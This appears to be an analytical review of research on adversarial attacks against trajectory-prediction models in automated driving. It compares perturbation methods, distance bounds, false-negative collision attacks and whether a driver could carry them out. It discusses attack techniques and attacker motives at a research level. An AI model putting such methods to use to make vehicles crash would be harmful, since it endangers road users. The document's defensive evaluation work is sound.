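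| Model | No attack | Positions, original limits | Positions, corrected limits | Controls, current state fixed | Controls, starting state fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 | 2.34 | 1.88 | 2.23 | 3.39 |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 | 2.66 | 2.20 | 2.54 | 3.81 |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 | 2.53 | 1.93 | 2.48 | 3.20 |
| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 | 2.76 | 2.17 | 2.49 | 3.58 |

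With the original limits, between 9% and 14% of the trajectories broke the curvature limit. These figures cover only curvature, so some trajectories may be impossible to drive for other reasons. With the corrected limits, no trajectory broke the curvature limit, but the attack stopped working, raising the error by at most 3%.

Trajectories that a car can drive also mislead the models. The attack on the controls raised the error by 70% to 85% without any violations when only the starting state was fixed. The corrected position attack probably failed because it is a poor search method. It scales down the whole perturbation after every violation, which leaves little of it when the limits are strict. A tester who had run only the corrected position attack would have wrongly concluded that the models were robust.

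The position attack may also have been weaker in this comparison than it could have been. Cao and colleagues gave every attack 30 rounds, while Zhang and colleagues used up to 100. The position attack raised the error of Trajectron++ with a map on nuScenes by about 150% in the original experiments, but by 35% in this comparison.

The attack on the controls did not need larger deviations to succeed. Cao and colleagues measured the Fréchet distance between the original and perturbed trajectories, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk along one path while a dog walks along the other. The distance was 0.25 for the position attack, 0.14 for the attack with a fixed starting state, and 0.06 for the one with a fixed current state.

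They also showed 50 of their trajectories, drawn on maps, to five licensed drivers. On average, the drivers judged that 2.2 of the 50 broke traffic rules, with a standard deviation of 1.3. This suggests that the trajectories look like legal driving, but it is a weak test of realism because the sample was small, there were no trajectories from the position attack for comparison, and a line on a map shows little about how abruptly a car brakes.

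Holding the current state fixed removes most of the attack's effect. For AgentFormer with a map, the attack then adds 0.40 m to the error instead of 1.56 m. Cao and colleagues infer that the current state is important for prediction, and they are surely right, but the test itself also explains part of the difference. As the previous section described, a changed current state can make the recorded future impossible, and the test then counts a correct prediction as an error.

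### Left turns at ten positions per second

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues tested this problem by constraining the car's future as well as its past. They used L-GAP, a driving-simulator dataset in which 16 people made left turns in front of or behind an oncoming automated vehicle. The turning car was the adversarial vehicle, and they used 1,024 of its trajectories. Trajectron++ received 12 positions, a tenth of a second apart, and predicted the next 12.

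The researchers set d_max at 0.9 m. When they perturbed controls, they limited changes in acceleration to 2 m/s² and applied the curvature limit described above. They also capped total curvature at 0.2 per metre and total acceleration at the extremes found in the dataset. The table shows results for attacks that aimed to maximise ADE, with the distance limit applied at each moment.

| What the attack perturbs | ADE | Largest shift | Mean acceleration |
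|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.12 m | – | 0.5 m/s² |
| Positions | 4.05 m | 0.77 m | 53 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.07 m | 0.71 m | 49 m/s² |
| Controls | 1.03 m | 0.84 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future constrained | 0.25 m | 0.15 m | 0.9 m/s² |

No car can drive the trajectories from the position attacks. Whichever error the attack aimed to increase, the trajectories required a mean acceleration above 36 m/s², nearly four times that of a falling object. Their mean curvature was at least 20 per metre, equivalent to turning on a circle 10 cm across. Shifts of less than a metre are enough to produce such values. By the zigzag formula, moving the car back and forth by only 13 cm each way at ten steps per second takes an acceleration of about 53 m/s².

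The limits from dataset statistics barely helped. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues attribute this mainly to the method, which limits only the total acceleration and not how far it may differ from the recorded acceleration. L-GAP also contains several collisions, whose extreme accelerations and curvatures loosen any limit taken from the data. They therefore admit that the dataset restricts what they can conclude about the original attack, and suggest basing the limits on a quantile instead of the extremes.

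Perturbing the controls instead of the positions produced about a quarter of the average displacement error (ADE), even though the car moved slightly farther from its recorded positions. Most of the position attack's apparent power therefore came from motion that no car can produce. The control attack still raised the ADE to nine times its normal value.

With the future constrained (the bottom row of the table), the car shifted by at most 0.15 m on average, a sixth of the 0.9 m per-step bound. It had to stay in a state from which it could complete the turn close to its original path, and this restricted it much more than the bound did. For an attacker with this goal, raising the bound to 1.5 m would probably have changed very little.

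Under the same constraints, an attack that maximised the error at the last step raised the ADE to 0.58 m, more than double the 0.25 m reached by the attack that maximised ADE directly. The ADE attack had therefore missed worse trajectories. In this experiment, the worst error from drivable trajectories with a consistent future was at least 0.58 m, nearly five times the original 0.12 m.

The researchers also tried a looser distance limit. The limit used so far applies to the time-indexed deviation, which is the distance between the perturbed and nominal positions at the same moment. The looser limit applies to the path deviation, which is the distance from the perturbed position to the nearest point on the nominal path, so the car can run ahead or fall behind along its path. They still applied the time-indexed limit at the last observed position to keep the turn possible.

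The extra freedom should help the attacker, but the ADE fell from 1.03 m to 0.74 m without the constraint on the future, and from 0.25 m to 0.22 m with it. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues explain that their penalty in effect counts the last position twice, which keeps the car closer to its nominal trajectory at that point. The drop therefore comes from how they enforce the limit and doesn't show that path deviation is the stricter measure.

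The ADE formula also compares the prediction with the recorded future, even when the attack has altered the car's future motion. Part of the remaining error may therefore come from correctly predicting the altered motion. The alterations were presumably small when the future was constrained, but the published averages do not separate this part from actual prediction error.

### Why the two studies disagree

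Cao and colleagues found that attacks on the controls do more harm than attacks on positions, but in the experiments of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues they did much less harm. Most of the disagreement probably comes from the sampling rate. By the formula above, a car can follow zigzags of up to half a metre at two positions per second, so requiring the trajectory to be drivable rules out only some of the perturbations a position attack could use. At ten positions per second, it rules out nearly all of them.

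The position attacks in the two studies also differed in how much their statistical limits restricted them. On nuScenes, the limits kept most trajectories within the curvature limit, which weakened the attack. On L-GAP, the same kind of limit barely restricted the attack, so the attack on the controls was compared with a position attack that could use impossible motion.

The absolute errors are not comparable because the models predicted 6 seconds ahead in one study and 1.2 seconds in the other. An attack that makes a model misjudge a car's velocity by 1 m/s produces an ADE of about 3.3 m over 6 seconds but only 0.65 m over 1.2 seconds. The traffic also differed, and left turns at one junction are easier to predict than traffic in 150 varied urban scenes.

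When Cao and colleagues fixed the current state, their attack on the controls was slightly weaker than the position attack on all four models. With that constraint, the studies' results agree that the position attack is stronger. The results also agree that an attack loses much of its effect if the perturbed past has to fit the car's recorded future.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues tested one model in one kind of scene. They call for tests on more varied data and closer study of how the bound's size, the control limits and the history length affect the results. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues addressed part of this in 2026 by applying the same attack method to two models and two datasets. On the left turns in L-GAP, the ADE rose as follows.

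| Model | No attack | Limit of 0.25 m | Limit of 0.5 m | Limit of 1 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.47 m | 0.66 m | 0.84 m | 2.06 m |
| ADAPT | 1.17 m | 1.87 m | 2.26 m | 2.95 m |

The size of the bound matters here, especially for Trajectron++, but on the real roundabouts described in the previous section it mattered much less than the choice of model. Attacks can therefore still do harm when the perturbed trajectories must be drivable, and an average from one model or junction does not reliably predict the result for another.

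### Smooth paths and small deviations

*SA-Attack* also aims for realistic trajectories, but without perturbing the controls. It criticises AdvDO because its trajectories gradually drift away from the recording and then fail to join up with the car's real future. *SA-Attack* first searches for the most harmful position shifts of up to 1 m, starting from 20 random perturbations and ignoring dynamics. It then simulates a car that steers toward a point some distance ahead on the resulting path. The curvature of the simulated car's path cannot change faster than a vehicle model allows, and the car has to end up at the first real position after the attack.

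On Apolloscape, this raised the ADE of Trajectron++ from 1.00 m to 4.28 m, and on nuScenes, with a map, from 1.99 m to 5.34 m. The maximum acceleration stayed within 1.8 m/s² in every scene. With the position attack of Zhang and colleagues, about 10% of the trajectories exceeded 6 m/s², which *SA-Attack* takes as the usual limit for an ordinary car. Cao and colleagues found similar violation rates for curvature.

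The low accelerations are partly a product of the method. It builds the new path at the car's average speed and samples it at equal intervals, so the car moves at a nearly constant speed even if it braked or accelerated in the recording. Suppose a car brakes at 3 m/s² for two seconds. Covering the same distance at constant speed would put it 1.5 m from its recorded position after the first second. That exceeds the 1 m limit, which the algorithm does not check again after the reconstruction. *SA-Attack* thus enforces smooth steering and a smooth join with the future trajectory, but not the per-step bound. Some of the prediction error may also come from erasing the car's braking, which is important for predicting what it will do next.

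In DTP-Attack, Li and colleagues impose no dynamic limits during the search, arguing that a trajectory close to a real one will naturally be realistic. The zigzag formula partly supports this at low sampling rates. A 10 cm zigzag requires an acceleration of 1.6 m/s² at two positions per second, the rate of both datasets they used, but 40 m/s² at ten per second.

Their results suggest that closeness is often not enough, even at the lower rate. An attempt to fake a manoeuvre counted as a success only if it shifted the prediction by the chosen amount and satisfied the vehicle model from *SA-Attack*. The search starts from a trajectory that already causes the chosen shift and rejects any step that would lose it, so nearly every attempt should have met the first condition. The average shifts were above the target for all models and directions, which is consistent with this. If so, most of the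 failures (19% to 59% of attempts) were trajectories that the vehicle model rejected.

Li and colleagues also report that attacks aimed at general accuracy multiplied the ADE by 1.9 to 4.2. They give no success rate for these attacks, so the averages may include trajectories that no car could drive.

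## Manoeuvres and interactions that the bound excludes

A trajectory that a car can easily drive may fall outside the per-step bound. Changing lanes, braking for a queue and pulling out at a junction all take a car several metres away from where it would otherwise have been, and most drivers do at least one of these on every trip. A 1 m bound excludes each of these manoeuvres unless the recorded driver made it, in which case every perturbed version of the trajectory contains it too. A test therefore covers only the manoeuvres in the original recordings.

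### One manoeuvre at a time

The table compares what a recorded car did with what an adversarial vehicle might do from the same position and speed. Both lane changes cross 3.7 m along a smooth curve.

| Recorded car | Adversarial vehicle | More than 1 m away after | Eventual distance from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its lane | Changes lane over 5 s | 1.7 s | 3.7 m |
| Stays in its lane | Cuts in over 3 s | 1.0 s | 3.7 m |
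| Drives at a steady 15 m/s | Brakes at 6 m/s² | 0.58 s | 19 m when it stops |
| Brakes at 3.5 m/s² for a red light | Drives on at 14 m/s | 0.76 s | 7 m at the stop line |
| Waits to turn left | Pulls away at 2 m/s² | 1.0 s | About 10 m once across the oncoming lane |

Zhang and colleagues derived the 1 m bound from the distance between the side of the car and the lane line, so the adversarial vehicle can start a lane change but has to turn back at the line. This is worth testing because an aborted lane change can make the ego vehicle brake unnecessarily. To test a completed lane change, researchers need a recording that already contains one.

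A cut-in is a lane change into a small gap, and the smaller the gap, the more dangerous it is. If a recorded car moves in 20 m ahead of the ego vehicle, the bound lets researchers reduce the gap to 19 m. At 20 m/s, that shortens the time gap from 1 second to 0.95 seconds. A cut-in 8 m ahead of the ego vehicle is far outside the bound.

Braking exceeds the bound soonest. A car that brakes at b m/s² is ½bt² metres behind its recorded position after t seconds, so at 6 m/s² it is 1 m behind after 0.58 seconds. To stay within 1 m for three seconds, it can brake at no more than 0.22 m/s², which is about the deceleration of coasting in neutral. The bound also leaves little room to vary hard braking that is already in the recording. If a car brakes to a halt from 15 m/s, braking τ seconds later moves its stopping point by 15τ metres, so the start of braking can shift by less than 0.07 seconds.

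Zhang and colleagues' statistical limits on acceleration would have excluded braking at 6 m/s² on nuScenes and NGSIM, even without a limit on distance. They wanted the bound to exclude ruthless driving, a description that fits running a red light but not braking for a queue.

A larger bound would not help much. With a limit of 4 m, the adversarial vehicle could complete a lane change, but it could also drive on the pavement or in the oncoming lane, and it still could not brake to a stop from 15 m/s.

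These manoeuvres matter because prediction models handle some of them badly even without an attack. Zhang and colleagues show a car braking for a stop sign while their models predict a steady speed. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s starts to brake at 3 m/s² just after such a prediction. The average displacement error (ADE) is 5.7 m over three seconds, with two positions per second. The three models had an ADE of 5.6 to 7.1 m under attack on Apolloscape, with the same horizon and sampling rate. An ordinary stop that the bound excludes can therefore cause about as large an error as an attack within the bound.

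### Timing and path

Much of what the bound excludes is a matter of timing, where the car follows the recorded path but does so earlier or later. The two distance limits that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues tested treat timing differently. If pₜ is the recorded position at time step t and p̃ₜ the perturbed one, the time-indexed deviation is

d_time(t) = ‖p̃ₜ − pₜ‖

and the path deviation is

d_path(t) = min over t′ of the distance from p̃ₜ to the line segment between pₜ′ and pₜ′₊₁.

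In the master's thesis that led to the paper, Hagenus (2024) argues that a time-indexed limit penalises deviations along the path too heavily. He says that speed varies naturally without much effect on the overall trajectory, whereas sideways deviations can turn one manoeuvre into another.

The car that brakes to a halt from 15 m/s ends up 19 m from its recorded position, but its path deviation is zero. A limit on path deviation therefore permits all braking, however hard, including a sudden stop in a motorway lane, which is not a natural variation in speed. It still excludes the lane change and the cut-in.

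Whether the bound excludes running a red light depends on when the recording ends. If it ends with the car waiting at the stop line, the path ends there too, and an adversarial vehicle that drives on breaks a 1 m limit one metre later. If it continues until the light turns green and the car crosses the junction, the path also crosses the junction, and the adversarial vehicle can drive through on red with zero path deviation. The same is true of the car waiting to turn left.

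When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues limited path deviation, they kept the time-indexed limit at the last observed position. With this combined limit, the search minimises the attack's own objective plus the penalty

−(1/n) Σₜ ln(d_max − d_path(t)) − ln(d_max − d_time(T))

where n is the number of observed positions, T is the last of them and d_max is 0.9 m. At a left turn, the car can therefore approach faster or slower than recorded, but it has to be close to its recorded position when the prediction begins.

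The extra freedom of the looser limit did not strengthen the attack in these experiments, probably because the car had too little time to use it and because of the double counting described in the previous section. The history lasted 1.1 seconds, and the attack on the car's controls could change its acceleration by at most 2 m/s². Under those limits, the car can get about 1.3 m ahead of or behind its recorded position, but only at the end of the history, when the time-indexed limit applies. It does not have time to fall more than 0.9 m behind and then catch up. Over five seconds, the same car could fall 4 m behind and return to its recorded position by the end, so longer tests might well give a different result.

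### Matching the past to the future

The length of the history also affects which manoeuvres the adversary can imitate. In an attack on a single prediction in nuScenes, the history spans 1.5 seconds, and a car that starts a five-second lane change is still within 1 m of its recorded position when the history ends. The adversary can therefore make the car look exactly like one that is changing lanes. The test then compares the prediction with a recorded future in which the car stays in its lane.

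In the left-turn example of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, a limit on position does not ensure that the car can still make the turn, because that also depends on its speed and heading. Suppose the car approaches at 6 m/s and accelerates steadily during the 1.1 seconds of history until it is 0.9 m ahead of its recorded position. It is then moving 1.6 m/s faster than in the recording, so on a turn with a radius of 10 m, its sideways acceleration would be 5.8 m/s² instead of 3.6 m/s². If it instead drifts 0.9 m toward the outside of the turn in the same time, its heading is about 15 degrees off, and it has to steer back before it can begin to turn.

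Both versions of the car stay within 0.9 m of the recording, but a model's prediction of a wide turn, or of no turn, may be correct.

Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues perturb the controls before and after the moment of prediction as one continuous sequence, so the future trajectory starts from the speed and heading the car has at the end of its past trajectory. For the future trajectory, they limit only path deviation, because the car has to complete the same manoeuvre but may do so slightly early or late. In the attacks on average and final error, this constraint reduced the mean acceleration in the observed past by around 40%.

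They conclude that without such a constraint, comparing the prediction with the recorded future gives no meaningful information about robustness. That seems too strong for a car driving straight ahead with shifts of a few centimetres, since it can easily continue as recorded. The objection is convincing for turns, stops and merges, where a small difference in speed or heading can determine what the car is able to do.

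*SA-Attack* solves the same problem more rigidly by steering the car back to its first recorded position after the attack. Hagenus prefers a corridor around the recorded future, which allows a search for a future that is itself dangerous, such as one that ends in a collision.

### Who gives way

Shifting a car 1 m along its path changes its arrival time at a junction by 1/v seconds, where v is its speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, that is a tenth of a second, so if the recorded car crossed the junction two seconds after the ego vehicle, every permitted version of it also crosses about two seconds after. But at 2 m/s the change is half a second, which could alter which vehicle goes first at a four-way stop or in a car park.

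Drivers often settle who goes first by responding to each other. Suppose the ego vehicle signals and starts to merge, and the driver behind the gap speeds up to close it. Accelerating at 2 m/s², that driver gains 9 m in three seconds, but the bound permits a deviation of only 1 m. A replayed vehicle cannot respond at all, but letting it respond would change little if it still had to stay within 1 m of its recorded trajectory.

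The bound also excludes courtesy. A driver who lets the ego vehicle in by braking at 1.5 m/s² for two seconds ends up 3 m behind the recorded position, but in a bounded test the adversarial vehicle can barely open or close the gap. The test can therefore be too harsh on a planner that counts on other drivers to make room, which may cause a collision that most human drivers would have prevented. It can also be too lenient on a planner that takes any gap that looks large enough, which may pass although an aggressive driver would have closed the gap.

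This objection applies to tests in which the ego vehicle acts. Most experiments so far only compare predictions with recorded positions, so the ego vehicle does nothing that another driver could respond to. Their results are useful for comparing prediction models, but they don't show how a planner negotiates with other drivers.

### When the gap is barely sufficient

Small shifts can still determine whether two vehicles collide. If a recorded car turns across the ego vehicle's path and clears it by half a metre, shifting the recorded car by 1 m is enough to cause a collision, even though both vehicles make the same manoeuvres in the same order.

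Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues designed an attack for this kind of situation, which they call a false negative collision attack. The adversarial vehicle drives into the ego vehicle's path while the prediction model continues to forecast a safe pass. The search minimises

min over t of ‖ỹₜ − eₜ‖ + (1/T) Σₜ ‖m̃ₜ − mₜ‖

where ỹₜ is the adversarial vehicle's perturbed future position, eₜ is the ego vehicle's position, and T is now the number of future steps. The average predicted position is m̃ₜ when the model receives the perturbed past and mₜ when it receives the recorded past. Minimising the distance between the vehicles brings about the collision, and minimising the sum keeps the prediction the same as it would have been without an attack.

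The attack was run on the L-GAP left turns, at the last moment when the ego vehicle could still have stopped before the junction. The ranges in the table cover both the time-indexed and the combined limits on perturbing the past trajectory.

| What the attack perturbs | Trajectories on a collision course | Largest shift in the past | ADE | Mean acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | – | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² |
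| Positions | 74% | 42–47 cm | 0.56–0.60 m | 36–40 m/s² |
| Positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 71% | 45–48 cm | 0.88–0.93 m | 38–41 m/s² |
| Controls | 72% | 5–7 cm | 0.11–0.12 m | 0.8–0.9 m/s² |

No car can drive the trajectories from the position attacks, so the relevant results are in the bottom row. There, the car's past trajectory differs from the recording by a few centimetres, and its acceleration is close to normal. On average, only 1.8% of the model's 100 predictions per scene showed a collision, compared with 1.5% without an attack, but 72.3% of the trajectories led to a collision.

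The few centimetres describe only the car's past positions, however. The researchers set no limit on its future positions in this attack, although their general description of the method includes one. After the prediction, only the limits on acceleration and curvature restricted its motion. Over the next 1.2 seconds, those limits allow the car to deviate by about 1.5 m along its path and, at 8 m/s, by more than 2 m sideways. Some of the collisions may therefore need a deviation larger than the 0.9 m bound on past positions, and the results don't show how many would remain if that bound also applied to future positions.

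The small shifts in the past also have a less alarming explanation. The search rewards an unchanged prediction, which is easiest to achieve by leaving the past almost untouched. The car can drive as recorded until the moment of prediction, then turn or accelerate into the ego vehicle's path. If the past is identical, no model can distinguish the two futures, so the failure to predict the collision is not specific to Trajectron++. Running the attack with no shift in the past would show how much the deception contributes, which I suspect is very little.

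The ego vehicle did not react either. In L-GAP it always drives straight ahead at constant speed, and the researchers checked for collisions against that fixed trajectory. A real ego vehicle would predict again a tenth of a second later. If it noticed the danger after half a second and braked at 8 m/s² for the remaining 0.7 seconds, it would be 2 m short of its expected position, which could turn some of the collisions into near misses. The 72% is therefore a rate of collision courses rather than crashes, although Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues are right that 1.2 seconds leaves little time to react.

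Even so, the experiment is good evidence that modest changes in acceleration and steering can turn a safe left turn into a collision course within about a second. How often this matters on the road is less clear. The L-GAP drivers had to decide whether to turn before or after an oncoming vehicle passed, so close passes are probably much more common in this dataset than in everyday traffic. In a later version of the work, Schumann and his co-authors tested two models on several datasets and again found higher collision rates under attack.

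Making the model predict a collision that would not happen was much harder. Attacking the controls for this purpose raised the share of predictions showing a collision from 1.5% to only about 2%. A false prediction of a collision is also the less dangerous error, because it leads to unnecessary braking, whereas a missed collision may leave no time to brake.

### Why researchers exclude new manoeuvres on purpose

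Defenders of the bound reply that it excludes new manoeuvres by design. If a car that was driving straight starts to change lanes, a model that predicts a lane change has made no mistake. Cao and colleagues give this argument for preserving the original behaviour, and Hagenus repeats it in his thesis.

Tests of image classifiers rely on the same reasoning. Researchers can call a classifier's changed answer wrong only if the image still shows the same thing, so they keep their changes to the image small. In trajectory prediction, the recorded future serves as the correct answer, and the bound is supposed to keep it correct.

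A bound on position only partly isolates the model's errors. Suppose a car brakes at 2 m/s² for one second. It is then 1 m behind its recorded position, which is still within the bound, but 2 m/s slower. If it holds that speed, it will be 13 m behind the recording six seconds later. A model that predicts this is correct, but the test gives it a final displacement error (FDE) of 13 m. To avoid this, researchers also have to make the past and the future consistent. Cao and colleagues' version with a fixed current state comes close to doing so, but it is a much weaker attack.

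A better defence of the bound is that researchers can start from a recording that already contains a dangerous manoeuvre. Zhang and colleagues did this with a car that was moving into the ego vehicle's lane, and a perturbation of up to 1 m delayed recognition of the lane change by 2.5 seconds. The same approach would work for recorded cut-ins and hard braking, but it works less well for running a red light, because ordinary driving datasets are unlikely to contain many examples of it. Researchers would have to simulate the nominal trajectory, and their choice of when the car enters the junction would affect the result far more than a perturbation of 1 m.

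## What an attacker who drives a car can do

Comparing prediction models doesn't require a real attacker, but Zhang and colleagues also present the bounded attack as something a person could do on a road, perhaps with software controlling the car.

To carry out this attack, the attacker has to follow a computed path closely, know or imitate the ego vehicle's prediction model, and forecast the traffic well enough. The effect has to persist despite small driving errors and across repeated predictions. The attacker also needs a reason to do this rather than pull out in front of the ego vehicle and brake.

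### Following a computed path

Several researchers doubt that anyone could drive so precisely. Yu, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving*, argue that limited coordinate precision and varying roads make it hard to keep a car on a pre-calculated trajectory. Lou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving*, point to kinematic constraints, the limits on how a car can move. *SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks on automated vehicles, calls precision the key challenge for such attacks. Yu's and Lou's teams propose deceiving the ego vehicle's lidar instead, so they have a reason to stress the weaknesses of driven attacks. Yu and colleagues give no figure for how far a car would stray from the computed path.

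An attack does not need motion that is impossible for a car. Cao and colleagues computed their trajectories from acceleration and curvature, and these still raised prediction errors by 70% or more. The stronger objection is that a human driver almost certainly couldn't follow such a trajectory accurately enough. The bound limits the deviation at each time step, so the car has to be in the right place at the right moment. At 15 m/s, driving 2% too fast puts the car 0.9 m ahead of schedule after three seconds, nearly the full metre that the bound allows.

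Software would follow the computed path more accurately than a human driver, and the accuracy it needs depends on the perturbation. If the attack is a smooth weave of 50 cm to each side every four seconds, the car's sideways speed peaks at about 0.8 m/s. If the software keeps the car within 10 cm of the path, an error with the same rhythm changes that speed by at most 0.16 m/s, so the prediction would probably still be wrong in much the same way. But a real car can't make a zigzag at ten steps per second larger than about 2 cm, so a 10 cm tracking error would be five times the size of that attack.

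Some attacks seem to depend on exact positions. As a defence, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues used random disturbances and averaging, which cut the error of Trajectron++ under attack by 85% but that of ADAPT by only about a quarter. This is only indirect evidence about tracking errors, because some of the reduction comes from the averaging. It suggests that imprecise driving would weaken an attack on Trajectron++ much more than one on ADAPT.

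A test in which someone drives a real car along an adversarial trajectory would settle much of this, but nobody appears to have published one. *SoK* credits Zhang and colleagues with showing that an adversary can drive a real vehicle along a crafted trajectory, but their experiments used recordings and a simulator. Lou and colleagues misled the prediction model of a real test car by placing cardboard around a parked vehicle, not by driving an adversarial trajectory.

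### Knowing the model and the traffic

A white-box attacker needs the parameters of the ego vehicle's prediction model. Lou and colleagues suggest getting them by manipulating the manufacturer's engineers or by reverse-engineering an identical car. Open-source driving software makes this easier. It is much harder if the target is a robotaxi whose operator doesn't sell its cars, because the attacker can't buy an identical one.

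Li and colleagues designed DTP-Attack to be more practical. Their search needs only a yes-or-no answer to whether a trial trajectory causes the chosen error. However, it runs for up to 1,000 rounds with at least two queries in each, and the attacker has to work out every answer from the model's predicted positions. An attacker in another car can't see those predictions, only whether the target car brakes or swerves. Each query would also take another drive past the target.

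The attacker could instead design the trajectory on substitute models and hope that it transfers to the target model. *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, a lecture on adversarial examples (Goodfellow, 2018), describes an experiment in which images designed to fool four classifiers reduced the accuracy of a fifth to at most 6%. Zhang and colleagues' trajectories transferred less reliably, but each was designed on a single model.

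Forecasting the other traffic looks easier, since the attack of Zhang and colleagues lost only about 5% of its effect when it relied on predicted traffic. The ego vehicle's speed is a bigger problem. Lou and colleagues criticise driven attacks for assuming that this speed is known. If the attacker expects 15 m/s but the ego vehicle travels at 16.5 m/s, after three seconds it will be 4.5 m, about a car length, ahead of where the attacker expected. The attack may still fool the prediction model into expecting a lane change, but the predicted path may now pass behind the ego vehicle, where the planner can ignore it.

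### Misleading one prediction after another

Yu and colleagues also object that a driven attack does not last. A model that uses six past positions receives all six perturbed positions only at the moment the attacker planned for. One step earlier, it receives five perturbed positions and one normal one, and a step before that, four perturbed and two normal, so its earlier predictions are closer to normal. Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem in their three-second attacks by optimising the perturbation for all the predictions together, but the effect on each prediction is much smaller.

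How long the error has to last depends on how the ego vehicle responds. In the fake lane change on Apolloscape, the predicted path crossed the ego vehicle's path in three consecutive predictions, spanning one second. Braking at 12 m/s² for a second would cut the ego vehicle's speed by 43 km/h, which is enough to cause a rear-end collision. A system that makes ten predictions a second and gets one wrong would brake for a tenth of a second. That would slow it by 4 km/h at most, and probably less because brakes take time to build up pressure.

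Apollo 6.0, which uses ten positions per second, braked in the simulator test by Zhang and colleagues. A misleading trajectory can therefore affect a complete driving system for long enough to make it brake, at least in one scene where the car followed its path perfectly.

### Cutting in and braking instead

Even an attacker who could do all this might choose an easier attack. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a stop sign. Researchers often imagine an attacker who alters a sign so slightly that people don't notice but self-driving cars misread it. This takes expertise and may not work on the deployed system. The attacker could instead knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to build cars that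 cope with missing ones.

An attacker who drives a car can cut in and brake, which is the equivalent of knocking over the sign. *D4+* (2025), a study that searches simulations for malicious patterns of acceleration and braking, gives the example of an aggressive driver who discovers that cutting in abruptly makes an automated vehicle crash. Malicious drivers anywhere could then copy the tactic without lidar, a prediction model or software. A trajectory computed for a few particular seconds of one traffic situation can't be reused this way.

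The choice also depends on the attacker's motive. Lou and colleagues list harming a particular person, damaging a competitor's reputation for safety, and causing traffic jams. An attacker who wants a traffic jam doesn't need to be subtle, since parking across the road would cause one. An attacker who wants to damage a competitor's reputation has the most reason to be subtle, because the crash has to look like the automated vehicle's own mistake and it may take more than one crash to do the damage.

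### What security researchers object to in norm bounds

Gilmer and colleagues sort attackers by what they may submit to the system. The first two columns below follow their paper, and the third applies the same classes to driving.

| Permitted input | Example | Equivalent on a road |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable: a given example with changes that nobody can detect | None found | Driving a given trajectory so closely that nobody could tell the difference |
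| Content-preserving: a given example with any changes that leave its content intact | A pirated boxing match, cropped to evade copyright detection | Making the same manoeuvre at another speed or position |
| Non-suspicious: anything that looks genuine | A disguise that a guard takes for an ordinary face | Any ordinary-looking driving, including lane changes and braking |
| Content-constrained: anything that delivers a payload | Spam or malware | Any driving that leads to a crash for which the ego vehicle seems to blame |
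| Unconstrained | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone | Ramming the ego vehicle or blocking the road |

Gilmer and colleagues surveyed well over fifty defence papers, nearly all of which start from a randomly chosen example and let the attacker change it by no more than a fixed distance. The closest match to this setup in their classification is an attack whose changes must be imperceptible, and they found no convincing case of one among real products and systems. Attackers may benefit from being hard to notice, but if a small change fails, they can make a larger one or start from a different example.

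The starting point matters at least as much on a road. A real attacker can choose the junction, wait for a convenient moment and decide which lane to approach in, whereas a bounded test takes the place, time and manoeuvre from a recording.

Gilmer and colleagues also propose asking whether the attacker could succeed without changing anything. In a test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary examples until the model gets one wrong. Goodfellow adds that the attacker can then keep repeating that example. Prediction models look vulnerable to this attack. GRIP++ had a slightly larger average displacement error on unperturbed highway traffic than under attack on Apolloscape, although the highway predictions extend five seconds ahead instead of three. A driver who found that some ordinary turn made a robotaxi brake hard could make the same turn every day.

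Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" and co-wrote the paper with Gilmer, sees more value in norm bounds, but not as models of real attackers. He calls norm balls, the sets of inputs within a fixed distance of an original, a toy game for basic research and compares them to geneticists' fruit flies. The game has clear rules, is easy to score, and is very hard for defenders to win.

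He thinks the limit is there to keep the correct label known, and that it doesn't matter whether people can see the change. The limit should therefore be as large as possible without changing the correct label.

The lane-width argument for the 1 m bound follows the same logic. It is a sensible way to set up a toy game, despite the problems with speed and heading described in the previous section. But Zhang and colleagues also use the bound to control stealth, and lane width has no bearing on that.

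### What stealth means on a road

Someone who suspects that a photograph was altered may be able to find the original, but there is no record of the path an attacker's car would have taken without the attack. The attacker may still want to hide the attack or their responsibility for it, rather than the car's distance from another path.

The ego vehicle might detect unusual motion, so *SA-Attack* defines a stealthy trajectory as a smooth one, without sharp turns or jerks. But Zhang and colleagues' detector isn't much of a threat to the attacker, because it flags more than a quarter of normal trajectories. If one car in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one flagged car in 3,000 would be. The ego vehicle could smooth the flagged trajectories as a precaution, but it couldn't treat a flag as evidence of an attack.

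Avoiding blame is probably more important to the attacker. In *Discovering Adversarial Driving Maneuvers against Autonomous Vehicles*, Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2023) built Acero, a tool that searches for manoeuvres that make an automated vehicle fail at a driving task while the attacker's liability stays low. They took seven tasks from documents of the United States road safety regulator and measured danger by distance and time to collision.

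Acero found 219 attacks on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, and 122 on Autoware, an open-source system for automated driving. In 73.3% of them, the victim hit a third vehicle, a pedestrian or a fixed object. Such crashes suit an attacker who wants to avoid blame, since investigators look first at the vehicles that collided.

A 1 m bound is a poor measure of liability. A driver who brakes at 3 m/s² because a lorry ahead is slowing down has done nothing wrong, but leaves the bound after 0.8 seconds. A driver who weaves a metre to each side stays within it, even though a police officer might well suspect drunk driving.

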